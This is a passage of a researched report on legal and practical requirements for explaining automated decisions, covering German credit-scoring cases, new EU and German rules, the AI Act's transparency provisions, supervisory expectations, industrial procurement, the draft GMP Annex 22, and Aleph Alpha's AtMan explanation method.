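The judges also argued that the formula would not help the claimant check his score, because he would not know exactly which data the agency had entered. This fits poorly with their finding that the agency had already told him repeatedly which of his data it stored and used. They then held that the agency's interest in secrecy outweighed his possible gain in knowledge, but they did not mention in their reasoning on this point that they had seen the formula. The court in Bayreuth took no evidence beyond hearing the claimant. So the procedure that the Court of Justice prescribed for secrets played little part in practice in either case.

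The two courts started from different facts. In Bayreuth, SCHUFA stated that it used age and sex only to identify people, not to calculate scores, and the judges rejected a request to prohibit their use in scoring. The Nuremberg judges assumed that SCHUFA did, in principle, take both into account, based on its privacy notice and statements by its chief executive and ombudsman. Neither decision mentions a test of the scoring system, although changing the age in a few files and recalculating the scores could have settled the matter.

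### Three further rights

Applicants for consumer credit now have two more rights, and the AI Act contains another. All three can apply even if a human makes the final decision.

| Legal basis | Trigger | Who must explain | What they must explain | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 18(8), Consumer Credit Directive | The credit check involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | The credit check, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
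| Section 37a BDSG | Someone creates a score for a decision about a contract, or a credit agency scores ability and willingness to pay | Whoever creates the score | Data and criteria used, weights of the most influential ones, how informative the score is, all scores and their recipients | 20 November 2026 |
| Article 86, AI Act | A decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with little effect before 2 December 2027 |

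Member states must pass their own laws to implement Directive (EU) 2023/2225, and the Austrian Parliament gives the same start date for these national rules. Germany has put the right into section 30(6) BDSG, which the official law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), published on 18 May. The borrower can demand that a person at the lender step in, explain the credit check, listen to the borrower's view and review the decision. The lender must tell the borrower about these rights once the automated processing is complete. If it refuses a loan because of information from a credit database, it must also say so without delay and name the database, the information it received and the categories of data considered.

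The right to an explanation applies if the credit check involves any automated processing, so the Nuremberg claimant would not have had to prove that the score was decisive. But the lender has to give the explanation, and while it can describe its own assessment, it may know only the number if it bought the score from an agency.

Section 37a is addressed to whoever creates the score, whether an agency or a bank with its own model. It replaces the doubtful section 31 and is meant to provide the legal permission that scoring has needed since the SCHUFA judgment. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report from April, contains the text with the official reasons. In return for the permission, the section forbids those who create scores to use several kinds of data:

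- special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin
- age, sex, name and data from social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- addresses

The old law allowed scores based partly, but not solely, on addresses. The committee considered this limit too easy to circumvent and saw a risk of discrimination.

On request, the creator of the score must disclose the weights of the categories and individual criteria that influence the score most. This requirement suits a points sheet, where an enquiry always takes off 20 points, much better than a neural network, where the same feature can raise one applicant's score and lower another's. The section also does not specify whether the weights are those in the model generally or those in the applicant's own case, although its wording on the score's informative value expressly refers to the specific score.

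On that last item, section 37a goes further than the Bayreuth judges, who saw nothing to explain because "a probability value is a probability value". The committee suggests comparing the score with those of other parts of the population, or stating a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a scoring system separates people who pay from people who don't. Creators must also keep the necessary information for a year, which matters for any later check because companies told the legislature that some of them had been deleting such data much sooner.

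Affected people can also contest a decision based on a score and have a human decide. The committee expects about 20,000 such cases a year and allows 15 minutes of staff time for each, including finding the data and drafting a reply. That is enough time to correct a wrong entry, but hardly enough to investigate whether the explanation accurately describes how the model treated the applicant.

Article 86 of the AI Act extends beyond credit to all the systems in Annex III except those for critical infrastructure, so a rejected job applicant or a person who has lost a benefit could invoke it. It requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An employer might satisfy this by writing that software ranked the applications, that a recruiter read the top thirty and that this applicant came 84th, without explaining why the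 system ranked them there. The article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Article 86 already applies, but the rules on which systems are high-risk have been postponed. A person who invoked Article 86 today would have to argue that the list of high-risk systems is enough on its own for the article to apply. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them has also been postponed, so many would not know they had anything to ask about.

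### Fines, objections and a possible change to Article 22

Two German authorities have fined companies for failing to explain automated credit card rejections. In 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected an application from a customer with a good SCHUFA score and a high regular income. When the customer asked why, the bank gave only general information about its scoring, unrelated to the case. The Hamburg authority's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025) reports a fine of €492,000 against a financial company for similar conduct. The company's software had rejected several customers with good credit ratings, and the company did not adequately answer their requests for reasons. The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and improved its procedures.

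In both cases, the customers could tell something was wrong because they were refused despite good credit ratings. A customer with average finances who receives a plausible but false explanation has much less reason to suspect a problem and complain.

Industry has objected to section 37a, mainly because it bans the use of certain data. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, welcomed the aim of legal certainty but argued that the draft failed to achieve it, and criticised the ban on address data, which allows no exceptions. The credit agency CRIF considered an earlier draft partly contrary to EU law, according to its entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister, *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024). This criticism has some force, because the Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that member states may not add conditions to certain general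 grounds for processing data. The legislature answers that section 37a only sets the terms of an exception to Article 22, which the GDPR expressly allows. In committee, the opposition party AfD argued that lenders could offer applicants better terms in return for consent to the use of the prohibited data, because consent is a separate exception.

The European Commission's November 2025 draft amendment to the GDPR would reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. A decision could then count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for banks to automate their own lending decisions, although applicants would keep the right to contest them. It would help credit agencies less, because they have no contract with the applicant, as the Bayreuth judges noted of SCHUFA. The proposal would also let controllers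 reject access requests that people misuse for purposes other than protecting their data. A credit agency might try to apply this to an applicant who wants reasons in order to sue a bank.

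## What builders and users of a system must be able to show supervisors

The rights described so far mostly depend on an applicant making a request. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare information in advance for the authorities and the organisations that use the systems. Four of its provisions concern explanation and will apply to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, from December 2027.

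| Provision | Who must act | For whom | Does it require explanations of single outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | Provider | Authorities and notified bodies | No, only information about the system |
| Article 12, automatic records | Provider builds in the logging; provider and deployer keep the logs they control | Provider, deployer and authorities | No, only a record of events |
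| Article 13, transparency and instructions for use | Provider | Deployer | Disputed |
| Article 14, human oversight | Provider designs the system for it; deployer appoints the staff | Staff who oversee the system | Staff must be able to interpret outputs, but the article prescribes no form of explanation |

### Documentation and logs

Authorities and notified bodies (outside organisations accredited to assess products) use the technical documentation to judge whether a system complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system is designed to optimise for, "the relevance of the different parameters", and signed and dated test reports. The provider must also describe any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements, and assess which technical measures deployers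 need in order to interpret the outputs.

A lender that uses a points sheet could attach the sheet. For a neural network, the word "parameters" is ambiguous, because engineers use it for the learned weights and the drafters probably meant something closer to features. Even with the second meaning, the file would contain only a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves overall and not why it reached a particular decision.

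*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), which discusses the first draft of the Act, calls this kind of explainability "compliance-oriented". The system must be explainable enough for the provider and, when necessary, the authorities to evaluate whether it conforms. For most stand-alone systems, including those for credit and recruitment, Article 43 lets the provider assess its own compliance. No one else checks these systems before they go on sale, and an authority may first examine the file years later, after a complaint.

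Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, including the input data that led to a match. It doesn't expressly require a credit-scoring log to contain the applicant's data or the model version, although the log would be of little use without them.

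The amended AI Act requires technical documentation to be kept for ten years but logs for a minimum of six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Seven months after a refusal, an authority might therefore find a complete description of the system but no record of the case. Nobody could then rerun the calculation to test the explanation that the applicant received. In Germany, the one-year retention duty in section 37a BDSG narrows this gap for credit scores.

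### Instructions for the deployer, tools for the overseer

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that may lead to risks. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its outputs, and include information that enables deployers to interpret those outputs.

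A bank that buys a scoring system will usually see less of its technical documentation than the authority does. In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2025) notes that the provider has to share only selected parts with deployers. This keeps the instructions readable and can protect trade secrets, but Schnurr adds that a summary must keep enough detail to inform the deployer.

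The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to deliver the system so that the people overseeing it while it runs can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation". The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

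*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) works through these duties for a hospital system still under development. The system predicts, among other things, how much longer each patient will need intensive care. When the unit is full, coordinators use the predictions to help decide whom to move to another ward. The clinicians make the decision, but the Act regulates providers and deployers and hardly mentions the people who use a system, except in a few places such as the oversight article, Article 14. Hummel and colleagues add explanation methods so that the coordinators can see what lies behind a prediction, but they hold that such methods can't fulfil all the obligations on their own. They also observe that the Act sets obligations without concrete technical requirements. Under Article 14, for example, the coordinator must be able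 to interpret a prediction of "two more days", but the article doesn't tell engineers how to make that possible.

### Whether Article 13 allows opaque models

On the strictest reading, Article 13 requires built-in explainability, because high-risk systems must be "designed and developed" so that they are "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The compliance website agentliability-eu concludes that a provider cannot comply by writing a clear manual for an opaque system. An anonymous website carries little authority, but the Act's non-binding preamble gives the argument some support. *Recital 72*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says systems should be designed "to enable deployers to understand how the AI system works", which is more than understanding what it is good at. Requiring built-in explainability would severely restrict the use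 of opaque models. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) noted of the draft that if input data had to be entirely traceable, nobody could use black-box systems for high-risk purposes, which might unduly hinder innovation in fields such as healthcare.

Schnurr takes nearly the opposite view, that information about the system as a whole is generally enough to make its outputs interpretable. A provider could supply it in an extended model card, a standard sheet that describes a model's purpose, training data and test results. Readable models or post-hoc methods would become compulsory only in specific fields where analysis showed that they were feasible and reduced the risk in question. The phrases "where applicable" and "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" fit this reading well. Schnurr also relies on a 2023 analysis of the draft by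 Panigutti and colleagues, who found no duty to use explanation methods and regarded documentation and human oversight as the main instruments. Schnurr wrote the paper for a project of the Brussels think tank CERRE. Amazon, Microsoft and several other members, including two public regulators, supported the project.

Others think that deployers need explanations of single outputs and that post-hoc methods can provide them. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) found that Article 13 of the draft called for explanations before anyone runs the system, in the form of instructions, while Article 14 seemed to call for explanations after an output. The German appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as a direct source of the information that Article 13 lists. Günther, Szabados and colleagues propose explanation cards,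 which add to a post-hoc explanation a plain statement of what the reader may and may not conclude from it. One card, based on old data, advises a refused applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a new job might change the result.

The wording supports this third group on one point. The instructions must describe "the technical measures put in place to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs", and Article 14 refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available". If every high-risk model had to be readable on its own, such tools would be largely unnecessary.

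The draft AI Act required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, but the final text requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023) found that amendments had weakened transparency and explainability in general and shifted the focus to traceability and oversight.

Article 13 therefore probably does not ban opaque models. A ban would be one of the largest effects of the Act, and legislators who wanted one would hardly have left it implicit. But Schnurr's reading gives the overseer too little information. Suppose a loan officer sees the score of −4 that the small neural network gave the applicant with four enquiries. A model card may include an accuracy figure of 90 per cent and a warning about weaker results for the self-employed, but the officer still can't tell whether this score is one of the mistakes. Schnurr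 suggests that a system could instead show how uncertain a specific output is, which would at least help the officer see which scores to doubt, though it would not give the applicant a reason.

The bank may also need the software company's help to give the applicant the explanation that Article 86 requires. The company could argue that Article 13 does not oblige it to help, because that article ties transparency to the obligations in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a separate chapter on remedies. The bank could reply that it cannot use a score "appropriately" if it can't lawfully explain the result. Günther and colleagues suggest that the bank could draw on cards supplied under Article 13 for its explanation, but a careful bank would write the company's help into the contract.

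### Scoring the methods against the law

Sovrano and colleagues assume that providers will use post-hoc methods, and ask which ones suit which provision. They leave out models that people can understand without such methods, so their results can't settle the dispute over Article 13.

A legal expert on the team read the provisions literally, then in light of guidance, case law and scholarship. For each duty, the team noted whom it addresses, what needs explaining and when, and used this to derive the properties an explanation needs. The properties are grouped under faithfulness, robustness (which includes stability and resistance to manipulation) and complexity. Each property received a legal weight λ of 1 if mandatory, 0.75 if preferable and 0.5 if partly required. Under Articles 13 and 14, for example, an explanation must include the features that mattered and should preferably leave out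 those that didn't.

This step involves a good deal of interpretation. The Act never uses the word "faithfulness", and the closest requirement in these articles is that instructions be complete and correct.

The team then rated ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on each property, relying on published research. ChatGPT supplied the first estimates, and the researchers revised every one of them. For each group of properties they calculated a weighted average,

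w = Σ λₛ · ratingₛ / Σ λₛ

with the ratings rescaled so that 5 becomes 1. A method's score for a provision is the plain average of w over the groups that the provision requires. Methods of the wrong kind drop out first. LIME, for instance, explains only single outputs after the event, so it can't compete under Article 11, which concerns the whole system before its use.

| Provision | First | Second | Third |
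|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

SHAP divides an output among the features, and RuleSHAP uses those shares to build a set of if-then rules. Anchors produces a short rule that covers the case being explained, and a partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes with one feature. Under Article 86, the formula gives DiCE, a method for finding counterfactual explanations, 0.67, the same score as RuleSHAP.

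Sovrano and colleagues raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2 to test how much the ranking depended on their choices, and the order stayed the same. The order could not have changed for faithfulness and robustness under Article 11, however, because every property in those groups is mandatory and an equal shift in their weights cancels out.

They did not vary the ratings, and the Article 11 result depends heavily on them. SHAP gets 0.87 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for complexity, an average of 0.76. If its rating for stability were 3 instead of 4, the average would fall to 0.72 and RuleSHAP would come first. RuleSHAP also comes first, with 0.75, if complexity counts twice as much as each of the other groups, while SHAP drops to third with 0.72. The team acknowledges that it chose to weight the three groups equally, and nothing in the Act requires this. SHAP would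 keep its lead under Articles 13 and 14 even with a stability rating of 2.

That rating of 4 is questionable. Sovrano and colleagues justify it by saying that SHAP is usually stable "for a fixed model and input", but that describes reproducibility, not stability. Günther and colleagues show that with an unstable model, patients of almost the same age can receive SHAP values for age with opposite signs. They also cite a proof that SHAP values are uninformative about a model unless one can assume something about how simple or stable it is. A provider that picks SHAP because it scores highest in the table would still have to show that it works for its model. Sovrano and colleagues similarly say that their scores help in choosing a method but do not prove compliance.

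### What financial supervisors accept

Banks and insurers can meet some of the AI Act's duties through the rules they already follow. Under the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, a financial institution that complies with the governance rules in financial services law meets most of the duty to run a quality management system, except the parts on risk management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Complying with those rules also meets its duty as a deployer to monitor a system in use. It keeps the logs and technical documentation with its existing regulatory files. Much of what a bank must show therefore depends on what its financial supervisor already expects.

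Those expectations are oldest for internal models, which banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Banks need permission to use them. For credit risk, Article 171 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires documentation that lets third parties understand how the bank assigned a borrower to a rating grade, replicate the assignment and judge whether it was appropriate. This documentation comes closer to an auditable reason than anything in Articles 11 to 14 of the AI Act, but it is meant for auditors and supervisors, and the borrower never sees it.

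In July 2025, the European Central Bank added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models. It expects machine learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. A bank that wants to replace a simple formula with a neural network therefore has to show that the improvement in predictions justifies the loss of clarity.

Germany's financial supervisor BaFin and its central bank, the Bundesbank, had taken a similar position in a 2021 joint consultation on machine learning in risk models. They treated opacity as a risk that a bank has to control, and did not rule out opaque models. They saw promise in post-hoc methods but cautioned that these are often models themselves, with their own assumptions and weaknesses.

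In August 2025, the European insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion on AI governance that covers insurance systems the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, such as those for pricing car insurance or handling claims. Insurers should be able to explain the outcomes of these systems meaningfully, giving supervisors and auditors a comprehensive explanation and customers a simple, non-technical one. Where a model is hard to explain fully, EIOPA accepts other safeguards to supplement the explanation, such as closer human oversight and limits on what the system may do.

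Switzerland is outside the AI Act, and its supervisor FINMA set out its expectations in a December 2024 guidance note. FINMA had observed that institutions often could not understand, explain or reproduce the results of their AI applications, and so could not assess them critically. An institution that has to justify decisions to clients, investors, staff, auditors or FINMA itself should know what drives the application's results and how they behave under different conditions.

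This willingness to accept less explanation in return for other controls makes sense for the risks that financial supervisors mainly exist to contain. If a model misjudges some borrowers, a bank can watch its overall default rate, hold more capital or cap the amount it lends based on the model's output. None of these measures helps a person the model wrongly rejected. The bank loses little from a mistaken refusal, and its default figures won't reveal the mistake because they cover only people who received loans.

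### Standards

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the harmonised standards meant to turn Articles 9 to 15 and 17 into technical requirements. The planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight would matter most for explanations, but it was still in development in October 2026. Günther and colleagues expect providers to rely heavily on these standards. Schnurr would also like standards for individual fields, which could specify where readable models or post-hoc methods are necessary.

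Until then, each provider has to defend its own interpretation of "sufficiently transparent". Where no harmonised standards have been applied, Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe in detail how the provider met the requirements instead. National authorities offer some help. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Technical documentation guideline*, which grew out of a trial programme for high-risk systems, and a companion *Human oversight guideline*.

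Outside the European programme, ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, in 2025. It sets out what different groups, from developers to end users, may want from explanations, describes the available methods, and gives guidance on choosing methods to suit those aims at each stage of a system's life. Buyers and suppliers can use it as a common vocabulary for contracts. But it sets no minimum level of faithfulness for explanations, and because it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, a provider that follows it gains no presumption of conformity.

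## What industrial buyers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland ask for

A factory or a public office that buys an AI system can ask for more explanation than the law requires, or for a different kind. *Erklärbare KI* (2021), a study for a technology programme of Germany's federal economics ministry, already distinguished explanations of single decisions from explanations of whole models, and users' needs from auditors'. Many requests for "explainable AI", however, concern the component, machine or document that the system deals with, rather than the model itself.

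### Five requests under one name

*Responsible AI in Business* is a guide from a publicly funded project for automotive suppliers around Wuppertal and Düsseldorf. Employers' associations and branches of the metalworkers' union IG Metall support the project. The guide lists situations in which firms need explanations. If a system classes a component as defective, the firm needs to know why so that it can handle complaints and audits. Service staff need to understand why one customer's complaint takes priority over another's. A personnel department has to justify its shortlist to applicants and to the works council, the employees' elected representatives.

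This advice comes from people close to the firms and doesn't show how many buyers make these requests. The guide gives no figures for its claims that explainable systems save time in audits and reduce liability risks.

| Request | What the buyer wants to know | What usually settles it | Is an auditable reason necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of an answer | Which document supports it | Reading the document | No, as long as someone reads it |
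| Cause of a machine fault | What is wrong with the machine | Inspecting the machine | Mainly for false alarms |
| Certification | Whether the system meets set requirements | Tests, documentation and logs | Rarely |
| Acceptance by staff and works council | Whether the system is useful and fair to employees | Trial use and agreed limits on data | Yes, for decisions about individual employees |
| Protection from liability | Whether the firm can prove that it took care | Test reports, logs and maintenance records | Only if the dispute turns on one output |

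These cases differ in whether anyone can check the output without the model. Suppose an inspection system rejects a shaft as too thick. An inspector can measure it, find 20.03 mm where the drawing allows up to 20.02 mm, and settle the complaint without knowing anything about the model. No such measurement can confirm that a job applicant should rank 84th, so that ranking, like a credit score, needs an auditable reason.

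A contract that says only "the system must be explainable" doesn't specify what must be explained or which system must explain it. Leue and colleagues class explainability as a non-functional requirement, a quality the system must have in addition to the tasks it performs. They also distinguish the system that gives an explanation from the system it explains, as when a smart-home app explains what a coffee machine is doing. A factory should make the same distinction in its contract, because an explanation of the monitoring software's alarm may give little information about the machine.

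### Answers with a source

Companies and public authorities often use language models to answer questions about their own documents. The software searches the documents, adds the passages it finds to the question, and has the model write an answer with references. A technician who asks how tight a bolt should be might get the answer "45 newton metres (service manual, page 112)."

The technician can open page 112. If the page lists 54, the reference has let the technician catch a wrong answer. If it lists 45, the technician has good grounds for using that value, even if the model took the number from its training data and added the page reference afterwards. In that case the reference is a justification and not an auditable reason, but a justification is enough for tightening a bolt.

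The difference matters when the manual changes. If the new edition gives 50, a model that never relied on the page may still answer 45 and cite page 112. A buyer can test for this before signing by changing the number on the page and checking whether the answer changes to match. The software's log of retrieved passages is not enough, because a model can receive a passage without using it.

References also don't show what the model left out. If page 140 sets a lower value for aluminium housings, a technician who checks only the cited page 112 will damage the housing. Public authorities face the same problem when an official checks the cited paragraph of a regulation but not the exception two paragraphs later.

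### Faults, certificates and liability

Suppose a monitoring system warns that a milling machine will soon fail, and an explanation method attributes the warning to a rise in vibration. The technician may find a worn bearing or a loose sensor. The explanation is faithful in both cases, because the vibration reading did produce the warning. It doesn't identify the fault, but the technician can use it to decide where to look first. It becomes more valuable when the machine turns out to be working properly, because the engineers then need to know what caused the false warning.

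Certification depends mostly on tests and records. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour can evolve through machine learning. Machines with such control systems must be able to record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. An assessor can use repeated trials to establish that a machine stops when a person comes near. Explanations could help find the conditions in which it wouldn't stop, but they can't replace the trials.

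An explanation may not protect buyers from liability. *Responsible AI in Business* says that companies remain liable for their products whether or not they use AI. It adds that a company that puts its own logo on someone else's system can become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

The new EU Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not. A manufacturer with good test reports and logs can answer such an order. An auditable reason for the output that caused an accident may help the manufacturer or prove the injured person's case. Businesses cannot claim their own losses under the directive, so a factory whose production line has stopped still depends on its contract with the supplier for compensation.

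### Works councils

A German works council can delay an AI system's introduction. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement or a conciliation board's ruling before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any technology capable of such monitoring, which includes much of the software that records who did what. Since 2021, section 80 has also treated an expert as necessary whenever the council must assess the use of AI, so the employer can't dispute the need for one. Section 95 gives the council a say over guidelines for selecting staff even if an AI system draws them up.

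Austrian works councils have a comparable veto over many systems that process staff data, although a conciliation board can override it. Swiss staff representatives mostly have rights only to information and consultation, but a Swiss ordinance prohibits systems meant to monitor employees' behaviour. From December 2027, the AI Act will require employers in the EU to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

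A works council can negotiate most of its terms without an explanation of any output. It can agree with the employer which data the system records, who may see them, when the employer deletes them and what the employer may not use them for. An expert can then check the settings and the logs.

A log may not explain a decision about an individual employee. Suppose a scheduling system gives someone night shifts for three months. The log confirms the shifts, but the employee wants to know whether earlier sick leave influenced the assignment. The works council's expert could test the employer's explanation by removing the sick days from a copy of the file, running the schedule again and seeing whether the night shifts disappear. Few people who are refused credit can test the lender's explanation this way.

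Whether people accept an explanation is a poor measure of whether it is true. According to the guide, people lose trust in a system once they have seen it make an error that nobody can explain. That is plausible, but a convincing false explanation would preserve their trust just as well as a correct one. An employer that only asks staff whether they find the explanations helpful will not notice when the explanations are false.

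### Annex 22 and the making of medicines

The pharmaceutical industry has the most specific text on explanations. Medicine makers in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of quality rules that inspectors enforce. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, has new draft guidelines on AI under those rules, called *Annex 22*. The draft also matters to Swiss manufacturers because Switzerland's authority belongs to PIC/S.

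The draft covers critical applications, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Its section on explainability has only two clauses. During testing, the system should record which features of the test data contributed to a result, such as the rejection of a product. The glossary defines a feature as a pattern in the data, so in a photograph it could be the dark line of a crack. Where applicable, the manufacturer should use SHAP, LIME or heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the output. Someone must then review the recorded features before the company approves the test results.

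Suppose a company tests a camera system on 2,000 glass vials, of which 100 are cracked. The system rejects exactly those 100. But staff photographed all the cracked vials in the same tray, which has a scratched corner, and the heat maps highlight that corner instead of the cracks. If the company had checked only accuracy, it would have approved the system, which might have accepted cracked vials as soon as someone replaced the tray. The review of features is meant to catch such errors.

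The requirement applies to testing, so the draft doesn't require an explanation for each vial the system rejects in production. Instead, the manufacturer should monitor the system's performance and check that new data still resemble the test data. Results with very low confidence may need the label "undecided". The AI must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well its human inspectors performed.

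The recorded features would be specific to each test case, but the draft includes no test of whether the model actually relied on them. It also requires models to give identical outputs for identical inputs, yet it recommends LIME, whose explanations can differ between runs on the same input.

Under the draft, the manufacturer must have the documentation and review it even if a supplier trained and tested the model. A company that buys an inspection system therefore needs a contract that gives it the feature records as well as the accuracy figures.

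It also allows a company to test the model less if a person makes the final decision, but the company must then monitor that person's performance like any other manual process. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes how such review can fail. A client had a tool that read reports of deviations in production and proposed a risk class for each. The quality team approved every proposal, and each looked reasonable. The company did not notice that one site never received a "high" rating until it compared several months of results.

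The model had learned from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a report lacked familiar words such as "sterile", the model rated the deviation low, or medium at most, though some should have been rated high. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

Bhandari rightly concludes that some errors appear only when someone looks at many outputs together, and the company found this one without any explanation method. But the reviewers had seen only the proposals, not the reasons behind them. An explanation such as "Low, because the report doesn't mention sterility" might have alarmed a packaging expert on the first day. The story is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

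### Generative models in critical uses

Under the draft, an opaque model such as a deep neural network with millions of weights can comply if it no longer learns during use and always returns the same output for the same input. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and the draft states that they "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In non-critical applications, qualified staff must take responsibility for checking that the outputs suit their purpose.

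This exclusion may be dropped. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. According to GMP Publishing, a major theme was that the guidance should not ban particular technologies outright. The European Medicines Agency's notes on a February meeting (EMA, 2026) record the industry's request to allow language models even in critical applications, given a robust risk-based framework. In a May interview with Cell & Gene, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, the chair of EMA's inspectors' group, said the drafters would consider judging a model by its impact on quality and patients, not by whether its output is repeatable.

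EMA then invited experts to a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* deal mainly with guardrails, which are controls that block or flag faulty outputs. One is whether any critical decisions exist for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. Others cover validation and traceability, but none covers how a manufacturer should explain a language model's output.

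If the final text allows these models, companies will have to work out how the clauses on features apply to them. A heat map can show that a model responded to the crack in a vial, but a list of influential words shows much less about why a model reached the conclusion in a two-page risk assessment.

EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending the final text of the annex to the European Commission. The annex was still a draft in early November.

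### Aleph Alpha and the sale of explainability

Aleph Alpha, an AI company in Heidelberg, tried to sell explanations of language models to industrial buyers like these. Its method was AtMan, short for attention manipulation. According to Scientific American (2023), Björn Deiseroth, Mayukh Deb and Samuel Weinbach of Aleph Alpha developed it with Patrick Schramowski and Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt.

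Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most use a design called the transformer, in which scores determine how much each token draws on the others, a mechanism known as attention. AtMan turns down the scores for one part of the input and measures how much less probable the model's original answer becomes. A simple way to express the relevance of a passage is

relevance = ln(p) − ln(p′)

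where p is the probability of the answer with the full input and p′ its probability with the passage suppressed.

Suppose a maintenance note reads: "Pump 3 stopped after the bearing overheated. The shift leader has the report." When asked for the cause, the model outputs "overheated bearing" with a probability of 0.80. If suppressing the words about the bearing lowers this to 0.20, their relevance is ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39. If suppressing the second sentence lowers it only to 0.78, that sentence's relevance is about 0.03.

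If a note mentions the overheating twice, the model can still use one mention when AtMan suppresses the other. The court in Bayreuth faced the same problem with two unpaid bills and told SCHUFA to group similar items. *AtMan* (2023) similarly looks for tokens that the model represents in a similar way, to suppress them together.

AtMan outperformed the leading gradient-based methods on several measures in tests on text and on images with text. Gradient-based methods work backwards through the network to calculate how sensitive the answer is to each part of the input. According to the NeurIPS conference version, *ATMAN*, this takes almost twice as much graphics memory as producing the answer, which makes explanations hard to offer in a commercial service. AtMan only has to run the model forwards again.

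The method scored higher on the text tests when it highlighted the passage that contained the correct answer. That shows agreement with what a human reader would expect, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since the model may have known the answer without the passage. An outsider with access to the model can still test a relevance score by suppressing the passage and checking whether the answer's probability falls. The score doesn't show how the passage led to the answer or whether the answer is right.

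Aleph Alpha built the method into its own language model in April 2023. Customers could see which parts of a prompt had raised or lowered the probability of the output. Aleph Alpha's *Attention manipulation (AtMan)* also describes how they could suppress or amplify passages to steer the model. In heise online's *Control AI*, the founder, Jonas Andrulis, made the sales claim that the company's "control" models were the only ones on the market that solved tasks with "explainability, reproducibility and trust". Many of the customers were public bodies in the EU, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but this doesn't show whether officials looked at the relevance scores before they relied on an answer.

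Aleph Alpha later stopped competing to build large language models and parted with Andrulis, as The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports. In April 2026 it announced it would join the Canadian AI company Cohere, with €500 million in financing from the German retailer Schwarz Group. They signed the agreement in September, and Retail-News' *Transatlantische KI* (2026) gives Berlin and Toronto as the joint head offices.

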